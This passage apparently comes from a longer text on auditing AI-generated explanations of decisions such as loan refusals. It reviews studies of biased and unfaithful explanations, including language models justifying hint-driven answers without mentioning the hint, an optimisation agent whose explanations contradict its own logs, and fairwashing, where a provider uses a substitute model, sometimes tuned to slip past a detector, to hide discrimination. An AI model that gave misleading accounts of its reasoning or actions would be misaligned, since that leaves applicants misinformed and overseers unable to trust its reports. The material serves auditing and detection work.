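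A probe can change who receives the explanation, as these do, or who the explanation is about. It can also change the character that the language model plays, which is easy to mistake for a change of recipient. For example, a prompt that begins "You are a loan officer" tells the model to think like a loan officer but doesn't tell it to write for one.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three language models classify 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech and list the words that led to each verdict. The models did this three times as each of 21 characters, who each had one trait, such as an age, a religion or a political view. The researchers measured agreement between characters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

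For GPT-OSS-120B, agreement on the verdict ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 across traits. Mistral Medium scored at least 0.83 for every trait except political view, where it fell to 0.57. Its characters defined by political view still agreed fairly well on which words mattered, at 0.75. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that characters can cite much the same evidence for different verdicts. An auditor who checked only whether two role versions name the same features would miss this kind of disagreement.

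None of the characters that a model was asked to play made it significantly better at picking the words that human readers had picked, and several made it worse. A lender should therefore tell the model whom it is writing for without asking it to play that person.

### Explanations about different people

Differences between roles can be legitimate, but there is rarely a good reason for two applicants with the same finances to get different explanations in the same role. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field, express this as a condition:

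P(E | X = x, A = a) = P(E | X = x, A = b)

Here E is the explanation, X is the set of features relevant to the decision, and A is a protected attribute such as sex, with a and b as two of its values. People with the same relevant features should be equally likely to receive any given explanation, whichever group they belong to. Because the condition is about probabilities, one letter to a man and one to a woman can't establish whether a system meets it.

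In the survey's example, two loan applicants differ only in their group. Both get the loan, but the scoring model penalises one of them more for debt and rewards the other more for income. The unfairness here is in the scoring model, and accurate letters would reveal it. The scoring model can also be fair while the language model that writes the letters treats people differently.

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each prompt stated the decision, so the models had only to justify it. Each model answered every scenario twice, with only the name or another sign of the person's group changed, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda compared the two texts in each pair on eight measures of the writing, including length, tone, hedging and reading difficulty.

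All eight measures showed highly significant differences. The two texts in each pair differed in length by an average of 29.9 words and a median of 13.5. The average difference was 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes justified a decision in under ten words for one person and in several paragraphs for another.

These results are weaker than they look, because Veldanda tested whether the difference in length was above zero, regardless of which text was longer. Any variation makes that difference positive, even variation that has nothing to do with names. The models ran at temperature zero, but the test by He and colleagues showed that a model can still give different answers to the same prompt at that setting. Veldanda didn't run the same name twice, so nobody knows how much of the 29.9-word difference is due to chance.

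The averages that keep the direction of the difference are more informative, because chance differences tend to cancel out. Veldanda reports 25 of these averages, of which only four are significant. Explanations about women were 17.3 words longer than those about men and gave more separate reasons. Explanations about Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those about Christians and were slightly harder to read, but this comparison used only eight scenarios. There was no significant difference by race or age.

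Veldanda also told the two most variable models to ignore personal characteristics. The differences in length and tone didn't shrink significantly, and Qwen3's average difference in length rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words. Veldanda suggests that the models may have learned these inequalities in training, so a prompt can't remove them. But if most of the variation is chance, telling a model to ignore names wouldn't reduce it either. None of the eight measures covers whether the explanations were correct, so the study can't show whether anyone received false reasons.

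Van den Bulck and colleagues checked the explanations for correctness. They generated each explanation with the person's protected attributes disclosed, with them withheld, and with one attribute at a time swapped for that of another group. The scoring models never used these attributes, so a swap did not change the SHAP values. If the explanation changes after a swap, the attribute label probably caused it. If two groups get different explanations even when the attributes are withheld, the cause is something else in their profiles.

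Factual errors came mostly from the profiles. On the employment data, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 34% of younger employees and 67% of older ones. When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older, the figure was still only 32%. The errors arose because the model misread short work experience, which was more common among the younger employees. On the credit data, the model tended to put the state of the applicant's checking account first, regardless of the SHAP values. Because the checking account was less often the real top reason for women, the model identified the top reason correctly for only 65% of them, compared with 90% of men.

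Tone and coverage depended more on the label. In 38% of its explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their share dropped to 10%. The disclaimer is true, but it took up part of the 250-word limit for each explanation. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the features outside the top three when race was disclosed, compared with 28.0% when it was withheld. On the credit data, GPT-4o mini wrote more negatively about older applicants when the prompt gave their age as 25.

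This study also ran each prompt only once, but its tests took the direction of each difference into account, so random variation alone would rarely have produced significant results.

Hiding the protected attributes from the language model removed most of the differences in tone and coverage, but it did not remove the factual errors and sometimes added more. GPT-4o mini replaced an employee's real value with a more typical one in 20 of 38 cases when the attributes were hidden and in 6 of 38 when they were disclosed. Only hiding the attributes and using one of the two most expensive models, GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, left no significant difference between groups. With 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could have gone undetected. A lender that follows this example should still run the swaps on its own letters, several times per applicant, and compare the claims as well as the tone.

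## Testing an explanation against the model

All four versions of the loan explanation can agree with each other and with the evidence record and still be wrong about the model, for example because the attribution software analysed last year's model. To check, the auditor has to run the model that produced the refusal and see whether it behaves as the explanations describe.

How much an auditor can test depends on access. Anyone who can request an explanation twice can check whether it stays the same. An auditor who can also submit altered applications can check whether the features cited in the explanation affect the model's decision. With enough altered applications and some people to read the explanations, the auditor can also test whether the explanations help people predict the model's decisions. These tests assume that the lender uses the same model for the auditor as for applicants,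 which a later section discusses.

### Repeating the explanation

A stability test regenerates an explanation with a new random seed and measures how much the explanation changes. In their survey of responsible generative AI, *Who is Responsible?*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) recommend also adding a little noise to the inputs.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates attributions by sampling, on one fixed classifier. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. The study also found that attributions can change with how a feature is represented, which repeating the explanation with new seeds wouldn't reveal. When the researchers replaced exact ages with age bands, the predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP attribution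 changed a lot while the class stayed the same. Our lender could have this problem if the scoring model received account age in months and the attribution software received it in whole years. The −0.35 for account age might then be wrong even though the score was right.

Stability is only a first hurdle, because software that explains last year's model will give the same wrong answer every time.

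The auditor could try a second attribution method, but the two will often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods commonly treated as interchangeable was below 0.5 (1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation). According to the paper, such a disagreement is informative only if both methods compute the same quantity, and often they don't. In the loan case, the debt ratio contributes −0.90 under the January reference values and −0.60 under the later ones, and both figures are correct. The auditor should therefore first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, and then compare how they fill in features they treat as unknown.

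Better software won't remove all disagreement between attribution methods. The same paper cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, which includes adding up to the model's output and a form of faithfulness. A lender can therefore choose whichever method gives the most convenient ranking, unless it has to name the method in advance. Adding a third method wouldn't settle a disagreement between two, but altering the loan application and rerunning the model might.

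### Removing the cited features and keeping only them

A necessity test removes the features the explanation gives as reasons, which should change the decision. A sufficiency test keeps those features and removes all the others, which should leave the decision the same. For the loan model, removing a feature means resetting it to its reference value.

| Reasons given for the refusal | Score with these reset | Score with only these kept |
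|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +0.10, approval (pass) | −0.50, refusal (pass) |
| Missed payment | −0.60, refusal (fail) | +0.20, approval (fail) |
| Account age and missed payment | −0.25, refusal (fail) | −0.15, refusal (pass) |

The last row shows why an auditor needs both tests. A young account and a missed payment would be enough to refuse someone who was average in every other way. But this applicant's debts would have led to a refusal anyway, so a letter that gave only those two reasons would lead her to fix things that wouldn't change the decision.

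In a necessity test, the auditor should reset only the features that a letter presents as reasons for refusal. Suppose the letter truthfully says that debts led to the refusal and that income counted in the applicant's favour. If the auditor resets both features because the letter mentions both, the score is −0.15, which is still a refusal, so the letter fails the test even though it is true.

Raza and colleagues add that the auditor should compare the cited features with random sets of the same size. The debt ratio passes this comparison because resetting any other single feature leaves the refusal in place. In a model with a hundred features, resetting almost any twenty might reverse a close decision, so an explanation that named twenty at random could pass without this comparison.

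Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the language model GPT-4o in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*. GPT-4o labelled messages on industrial networks, such as those that run power grids, as normal or critical. Software had reduced each message to a few short codes for features such as its direction, its command type and the time since the previous message. After each decision, the researchers prompted GPT-4o again to copy out the codes that supported the label and suggest a single change that would reverse it. They then ran the altered messages through the classifier.

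With only the cited codes left, the label stayed the same in 95.64% of cases. Removing the cited codes changed the label in 73.15% of cases overall, but in 95.27% of critical cases and only 44.19% of normal ones. This is probably because a normal message has nothing suspicious to remove, so what remains still looks normal.

These figures would be more informative if Kong and colleagues had also reported the effect of removing random sets of codes of the same size, as Raza and colleagues recommend. In a message of about six codes, deleting any two or three might often change the label. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence fell further when it had cited more codes, by an average of 0.084 after one was removed and 0.200 after three were removed, but removing more codes might lower confidence regardless of which ones they are.

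GPT-4o usually identified codes that mattered to its decision, but the change it suggested reversed the label in only 23.43% of cases.

### Unrealistic inputs

One objection to both tests is that they run the model on inputs that would never occur in practice. An auditor who replaced account age with random values could create an applicant who missed a payment in January and opened her first account in February. The invented model still gives her a sensible score because each feature has its own separate effect. A random forest or a neural network was trained on no applicants like her, so a change in its score might come from the impossible combination of values rather than from the account age.

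*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several attempted remedies. One, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with parts deleted, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. This is little use to our auditor, since the retrained model isn't the one that refused the applicant. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated values and needs no retraining. Its developers had noticed that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the answer. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested different fillings on images and found that those which removed information most effectively also made the images least realistic. Using another model to fill the gaps didn't solve the problem.

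Explanations of decisions about text are harder still to test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may still predict the mood of a review after every word expressing it has been deleted, because the model can draw on its training. It may also refuse to answer because the text looks broken. Even removing a comma can change its answer. An auditor should therefore first submit the original text several times, then copies with trivial edits, and count how often the decision changes. If deleting the cited phrase reverses 30 decisions in 100 and deleting a comma reverses 25, the phrase explains very little about the decisions.

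Mayne and colleagues use only real inputs. In six of their seven datasets, they compare each case with another from the data that differs in at most two features. They had found that an earlier method of editing cases produced medically inconsistent records of cancer patients. The lender could make the same kind of comparison between past applicants, though with many features it might not find any who are similar enough.

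### Predicting the model's decisions

If an explanation describes the model correctly, someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. An auditor can measure it by having readers predict the model's decisions on altered cases with and without the explanation. The readers can be people or language models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Mayne et al., 2026) used this method with both.

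Suppose the auditor prepares 20 altered applications. Without the letter, readers predict 12 decisions correctly, and with it they predict 16. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

The letter has removed half of the errors. A misleading letter could lower accuracy and give a negative result. Measuring the share of errors removed, rather than the gain in accuracy, matters when decisions are easy to guess. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by only 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but this removed 11% to 37% of the errors.

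Hong and Roth (2026) used this test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to compare kinds of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions |
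|---|---|
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or short phrase, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The model's own justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The rewritten texts read better than the templates but helped much less, perhaps partly because the rewriter had to condense the evidence into one short sentence, while the template quoted it in full. This should worry anyone who uses a language model to turn a record into a friendly letter.

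Hong and Roth also found that a high score doesn't prove that an explanation is about the model. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, and still an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. So most of what the reasoning conveyed must have been about the passage. A loan letter could score well in the same way by stating that lenders dislike high debts, which is true of almost every lender. The auditor can check for this by testing whether the letter helps predict another lender's decisions just as well.

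### True reasons and wrong advice

Suppose the letter had read, "A recent missed payment counted against you. Once you have cleared it, we will approve your application." The first sentence agrees with the −0.20 in the evidence record, so checking the letter's reasons against the attributions would find no error. Running the model shows that the second sentence is false. Resetting the missed payment gives −0.60, so an applicant who cleared the payment and applied again would be refused again.

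In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) measured how often language models make this mistake when they explain decisions made by fixed rules. In one test case, a family applied for US public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact alone makes a family ineligible. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. If the family spent its savings and reapplied, it would be refused again, this time for owning a home.

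Under Arunkumar's criterion, recourse validity, an explanation is valid if changing one or more of the facts it cites, with everything else the same, would reverse the decision. These facts don't include what the person is asking for, since asking for something else isn't a remedy. When several independent reasons each rule the person out, a valid explanation must therefore cite at least one changeable fact from every one of them.

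The study used seven rule systems. Four control access to software and documents, and three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations, and a program used the rules to determine which explanations could lead to approval. In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough for approval in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons.

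Checking whether the stated reasons were true was almost useless for spotting invalid explanations when a refusal had several reasons. Arunkumar reports an AUROC of 0.49 for these cases across all 20 models, compared with 0.93 for the small open models when a refusal had only one reason. AUROC is the chance that a check scores a valid explanation above an invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

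Language models used as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct. They rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. A lender that wants to use a judge should therefore first test it on cases where the lender knows the answer.

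The strongest commercial models gave valid explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, while the smallest open models did so for 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, even the strongest group averaged only 84%. Telling three of the open models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. But telling models to name every rule behind the refusal added 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. When Arunkumar computed the full list of reasons and put it in the prompt, the three models averaged 95%.

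Even these figures overstate the models' performance, because an explanation counts as valid if some change to the facts it cites would work, whether or not it suggests that change. Arunkumar also applied the changes that the three models proposed when told to give advice. The models proposed a usable change in 81% to 86% of explanations, but it led to approval in only 17% to 21%.

Some refusals have no remedy because they rest on facts that an applicant can't change, such as citizenship. In the three benefit systems, such facts were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the possible cases with several reasons for refusal. These are shares of all combinations of facts, not of real applicants. The study didn't measure whether the models' explanations include this information.

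The original loan letter would pass, since resetting the debt ratio leads to approval. But suppose the lender also automatically refused anyone whose account was less than a year old, and the applicant's was ten months old. Her score with the debt ratio reset would still be +0.10, but the lender would refuse her anyway. The auditor should therefore run altered applications through the whole decision procedure, not just the scoring model.

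### Models that explain themselves

When a language model makes the decision, there may be no attributions to check, only the model's own account of its reasons. That account can be misleading. In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified those choices with reasoning that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

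*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple way to test an explanation against the model. The tester adds a fact to the input and notes whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the fact. A faithful explanation mentions the fact if and only if it changed the decision. Over many cases, the correlation between changes and mentions gives a score, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025. The 2026 paper also uses the test as a reward in training. If a lender's model was trained this way, the auditor should add kinds of facts that the training didn't use, in case the model has only learned to pass that test.

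Mayne and colleagues think tests with planted hints will stop working because better models don't fall for the hints, leaving nothing to detect. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Also in 2025, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models explain themselves better, while Matton and colleagues found the opposite.

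In the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave steadily more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The smallest Qwen model gave explanations that misled every predictor 15.1% of the time, while the listed rates for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models were between 5.8% and 8.8%. The failures didn't look like attempts to hide prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, a misleading explanation was about 1.4 times as likely if the altered case had a different level of education, but no more likely if it had a different sex or race.

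It isn't clear whether a model can report on its own reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it can't, because it writes the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that a model's own explanations helped predictors anticipate its decisions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge. But the same result could occur without self-knowledge if a model has habits that shape both its explanations and its later decisions.

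To avoid this problem, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate rather than a report of how the model reached its answer. For example, the model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. A good argument is useful to the doctor wherever it came from, because she can check it against the patient.

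This works well for officer 27 before a decision, but not for the applicant afterwards. "Your debts are high for your income" may be an excellent argument for refusing her, but if the model refused her for another reason, the letter is false and paying off her debts may achieve nothing. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and want explanations to be both faithful and useful.

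### Checking explanations against the log

An auditor can compare the explanations of an AI agent that works in many steps with a log of what happened. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Black Box* for an agent that speeds up optimisation software, which companies use for jobs such as scheduling. The agent changes the settings, runs the software and reads the log. Before each run it predicts what the log will show, and afterwards it records whether the prediction came true and why.

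Experts reviewed 60 of these verdicts, ten from each of six datasets, against the logs. They judged 45 of the explanations supported and nine contradicted, and found the evidence insufficient for the other six. In one contradicted case, the agent explained that a run was faster because each step of the search took less time. In the log, the time per step had more than doubled, from 0.338 to 0.784 milliseconds, and the run was faster because it took fewer steps. In another, the agent compared two negative numbers incorrectly and called the better result worse.

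In some of the insufficient cases, several settings had changed at once and the agent attributed the result to just one of them. The same error can occur when explaining the loan model. Resetting the debt ratio and the missed payment together raises the score to +0.30, and an explanation could wrongly attribute the approval to the missed payment, even though resetting that alone still leaves a refusal.

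The researchers warn that 45 out of 60 describes their sample and isn't an estimate of how often the agent is right, because they took equal numbers from datasets of very different sizes and some of the verdicts concern the same problem. Across all the runs with a clear verdict, the agent marked more of its own predictions as refuted (1,582) than as confirmed (750).

An earlier version of the agent read the raw logs itself and made elementary mistakes, such as taking a number from the wrong column. Luo and colleagues therefore had ordinary software extract the figures and label how reliable each one was. The earlier version also attributed results to things the log doesn't record, such as the time spent on particular search techniques. If a staff note said that the applicant's debts had risen since last year, and the lender's log held only this year's ratio, the auditor couldn't call that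 claim false. The right verdict would be "insufficient", and the officer would have to say where the claim came from.

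## Finding explanations that hide the real reason

An auditor can expose a false explanation by running altered applications through the model, but only with access to the model that made the decision. Applicants and consumer groups that collect refusal letters don't have that access. They know only the facts of each case, the decision and the explanation, and a dishonest lender can make up the explanation.

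The lender in the earlier example secretly refuses people by postcode and takes the figures in its evidence record from a substitute model. The substitute uses only debt ratio, account age, income and missed payments, and it also refuses this applicant. Everything the auditor sees looks correct. The base value and the four contributions add up to −0.80, the hashes match, and officer 27 compared the letter with the record in good faith and found no error.

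The four role versions also agree, but they would agree even if the record were false, so comparing them can't show whether it is true. The auditor has to compare the explanations with something else, most obviously the lender's decisions about other people.

### The bouncer problem

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) worked out what such comparisons can detect. They likened the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason.

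In Le Merrer and Trédan's theory, the provider's model puts every case into one of two classes, such as approved and refused, and identical cases always get the same decision. The provider admits to using some features and hides its use of others. They call the hidden features discriminatory, but the term covers anything the provider would rather not explain, such as a trade secret. A user can submit a case and receive a decision with an explanation, but can't look inside the model.

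The theory also sets strict rules for the provider, which must always give an explanation that is true of the user and fits the decision. A bouncer can't blame white shoes when the guest is wearing black ones, or give a reason for letting her in while turning her away. An honest explanation also has to hold for everyone, so if white shoes are the reason, nobody in white shoes gets in. The guest can't check this condition because she sees only her own case. If a provider can deceive people under these rules, it can also do so under looser ones.

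A single explanation cannot show whether the provider is honest. Every possible model that uses only the admitted features has an opposite that reverses all its decisions. One model in each pair refuses our applicant, so half of these models refuse her without using her postcode. Many of them would be absurd, but a dishonest lender needs only one that sounds reasonable. An honest lender that really used that model would send her the same letter, so she cannot tell from the letter whether her lender is honest.

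### What a second applicant can prove

Suppose another applicant has the same debt ratio, account age, income and missed payment, but lives in a different part of the city.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the four admitted features | −0.90, −0.35, +0.25, −0.20 | −0.90, −0.35, +0.25, −0.20 |
| Score from the substitute model, including the base value of +0.40 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
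| Postcode | North | South |
| Lender's decision | Refusal | Approval |

These two applicants are an incoherent pair, because they are alike in every feature the lender admits to using, yet the lender approved one and refused the other. The substitute model that explains the refusal can't explain the approval, because it always gives the same score to the same four inputs. The lender could use another substitute model for the second applicant, but no single model limited to the four admitted features could have made both decisions, so something else must have affected at least one of them.

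The pair doesn't prove that postcode was the cause, because the lender may have changed its model between the two applications, or an officer may have overruled the score. The model versions and officers' verdicts in the log would help the auditor rule these out. The two applicants may also differ in age or sex, so the auditor needs other pairs that differ only in postcode.

The lender must also have listed every feature it uses. If its letters mention "other factors", it can always claim that one of them explains the difference. The full list may be long. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that found up to 893 features used to place adverts on Facebook, and note that users may not know everything a provider collects.

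If a hidden feature affects any decision, at least one incoherent pair must exist, because otherwise changing someone's hidden features would never change the decision. A search through every possible case would therefore expose the lender. But 24 features with ten values each have 10²⁴ combinations, so an auditor who has checked a million of them without finding an incoherent pair can't tell whether one exists.

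### How long a search takes

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often such a search succeeds on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks to classify customers as good or bad risks, and treated four features as hidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then took 50 customers held out of training and swapped in the hidden features of each of the other 49, which made 2,450 tests per network. A test found an incoherent pair if the decision changed.

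If each test has probability p of exposing a pair, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives the number of tests needed for 99% confidence:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

With all four hidden features swapped, p was 4.25%, so n = −4.605 / −0.0434 = 106.04, which rounds up to 107 tests. The table compares this calculation with the numbers in the paper.

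| Features swapped | Tests that exposed a pair | Tests needed for 99% confidence | Number in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 490 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |

The paper also claims 99% confidence, but its numbers are higher than the formula gives for that level. They fit 99.9% confidence, with the numbers for employment and age apparently swapped.

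Even the lower numbers are a lot of loan applications for one person to submit. Le Merrer and Trédan add that a provider can limit how many queries it accepts and block anyone who sends too many. They also tried giving customers random values for one hidden feature at a time, which exposed a pair in 8.09% of tests. But random values can produce odd customer profiles, which a provider might recognise as tests and treat differently.

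The share of tests that exposed a pair also varied widely between networks. With all four features swapped, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points. For a network one standard deviation below the average, the share would be only 1.12%, and the auditor would need 409 tests.

An auditor who finds no incoherent pair can't rule out that one exists. After 107 tests without finding one, the auditor can be 99% confident that fewer than 4.25% of such tests would expose one. If a feature had as little effect as sex and marital status had in these networks, 107 tests would miss it about 75% of the time.

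Nobody designed these networks to discriminate, and Le Merrer and Trédan show that a lender that relied heavily on postcode would be easier to catch. If living in the north can only hurt an applicant, the share of incoherent pairs equals the gap in approval rates between otherwise identical people in the two areas. If the lender approves 70% of applicants in the south and 56% of their counterparts in the north, 14% of pairs are incoherent, and 31 tests are enough for 99% confidence. A lender that approves 10% and 8% favours the south by the same ratio, but only 2% of its pairs are incoherent, so the auditor needs 228 tests.

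### Searching the log and pooling cases

With a complete explanation log, the auditor could look for incoherent pairs without submitting any applications, but matching applicants can be hard to find. Suppose the log has 4,800 decisions for March, which make about 11.5 million pairs of applicants. If the model uses four independent features, each with ten equally common values, one pair in 10,000 matches on all four, so the auditor can expect about 1,150 matching pairs. With 24 independent features, each with only two equally common values, one pair in 16.8 million matches, so the auditor can expect less than one. Real features are often related, which makes matches more common, but recording incomes to the nearest pound makes them rarer.

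The lender's own description of its model can let auditors compare applicants who don't match on anything. Suppose the lender claims that lower debts, an older account, a higher income and fewer missed payments never count against an applicant. If it refuses one applicant and approves another who is worse on all four, its description must be wrong.

A more serious problem is that the lender writes the log. A lender that falsifies attributions can also run the auditor's search first, find the incoherent pairs, and falsify an input so that the two applicants no longer appear to match. An incoherent pair in the log is strong evidence, since the lender had no reason to invent it, but the absence of such pairs is only weak evidence. Applicants can check the inputs recorded for them if the lender lets them see their records.

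Applicants could also pool their own cases, which the lender can't edit. Le Merrer and Trédan recommend this and mention researchers who studied Uber's surge pricing with 43 accounts. They warn that a public pool would need to protect its members' identities. It would also need approved applicants, because an incoherent pair consists of one refusal and one approval, but people who got their loans have little reason to join.

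Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases an auditor's pool needs to check an explanation. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions in a region around one case. The auditor tests the rule on other people in that region. If the region contains 1% of all applicants, a pool of 1,000 provides about ten people to test it on. If the region contains one applicant in a million, the pool will almost certainly provide none, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the lender had made the rule up.

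The researchers prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. They also describe an audit that succeeds with about that many cases.

λ can be tiny when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which a linear rule for certain cases either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is one person in 27 with four features and one in 94 billion with 24. The example is artificial, so real loan data may be easier to audit.

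They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never audit its explanations. That goes further than their results, since they accept that some explanations of models with few features are auditable. Their theory also doesn't cover SHAP attributions like those in the loan record, which don't specify a region. Passing their audit is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can predict nearby decisions correctly and still mislead in other ways.

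Counterfactual explanations give a pool something more definite to test. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) studied how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a feature affects a model's decisions, and found counterfactual explanations extremely helpful. A lender that falsifies its records can falsify these explanations too, but they are easy to contradict. In its letter, the lender told the applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt ratio at the reference level and everything else the same. If the lender also refused a neighbour who had exactly those figures when the same model was in use, the explanation was false. The pool can show this without including anyone who got a loan.

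### One substitute for everyone

So far, the lender could choose a different substitute for each applicant. An auditor can make deception harder by demanding one simple model that explains all the decisions. If the real decisions include an incoherent pair, a model without postcode must get at least one of them wrong. The auditor might therefore expect to detect the deception by measuring the substitute's fidelity, which is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the real model.

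High fidelity often doesn't prevent a substitute model from hiding unfairness, because a few disagreements with the real model can hide a lot of it. Suppose 500 people apply from the south and 500 from the north, and the real model approves 300 of the southerners (60%) and 200 of the northerners (40%). A substitute refuses 25 of the approved southerners, approves 25 of the refused northerners, and otherwise agrees with the real model. Its approval rates are 55% and 45%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, even though the substitute matches 95% of the real model's decisions.

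Fairwashing means presenting unfair decisions through a substitute model that looks fair. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested it in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using four datasets on personal income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit card default. Among substitutes with less than half the real model's unfairness, the best had fidelities above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% respectively, not much lower than those of substitutes built without regard to fairness. The credit card result is less impressive because the real models there had at most about four percentage points of unfairness to hide.

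An auditor can't rely on such a substitute failing on people it wasn't fitted to, or after the lender updates its model. Aïvodji and colleagues tested both cases and found that fidelity was similar for new people and often carried over to other models. In one case, a substitute with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, found a better test, which looks at the kinds of disagreement in each group. In the example above, fidelity is 95% in both areas, so even checking it separately for each area would not reveal that the errors run in opposite directions.

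| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real approvals that the substitute also approves | 275/300 = 91.7% | 200/200 = 100% |
| Share of real refusals that the substitute approves | 0/200 = 0% | 25/300 = 8.3% |

An honest substitute should have roughly the same error rates in both groups. The detector calculates these rates for each group, combines the differences into one number, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs the real model's decisions and the ability to query the substitute, but doesn't need access to the real model.

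The threshold can't be zero, because an honest substitute also makes the real model look fairer than it is. Suppose the substitute approves 90% of the cases the real model approves and 10% of the cases it refuses, in both areas. The 20-point gap then shrinks to 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points, even though no one intended to deceive. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some understatement remains as long as the real model is unfair, even if the substitute's error rates are the same in both groups.

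Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a provider that knows about the detector and tries to avoid it. For one model of reoffending, the real gap between racial groups was 21.4 percentage points. With the detector's threshold at 0.2, a substitute with no gap escaped detection. At 0.1, the fairest substitute that escaped had a gap of 10.7 points, so this provider could still hide half the real gap, although the researchers call their detector robust.

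The auditor also has to choose which groups the detector compares. An auditor who compared men with women might find similar error rates even if the lender discriminated by postcode. And the detector tests a single substitute that covers everyone, so it can't test a lender that uses a different substitute to explain each refusal.

### Claims that detection is impossible

Shamsabadi and colleagues present a detector for fairwashing and prove that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated while the real model remains unfair. In their survey of fairness in explanations, Popoola and Sheppard list this work under "detection impossibility", but the impossibility result is about eliminating fairwashing, not detecting it.

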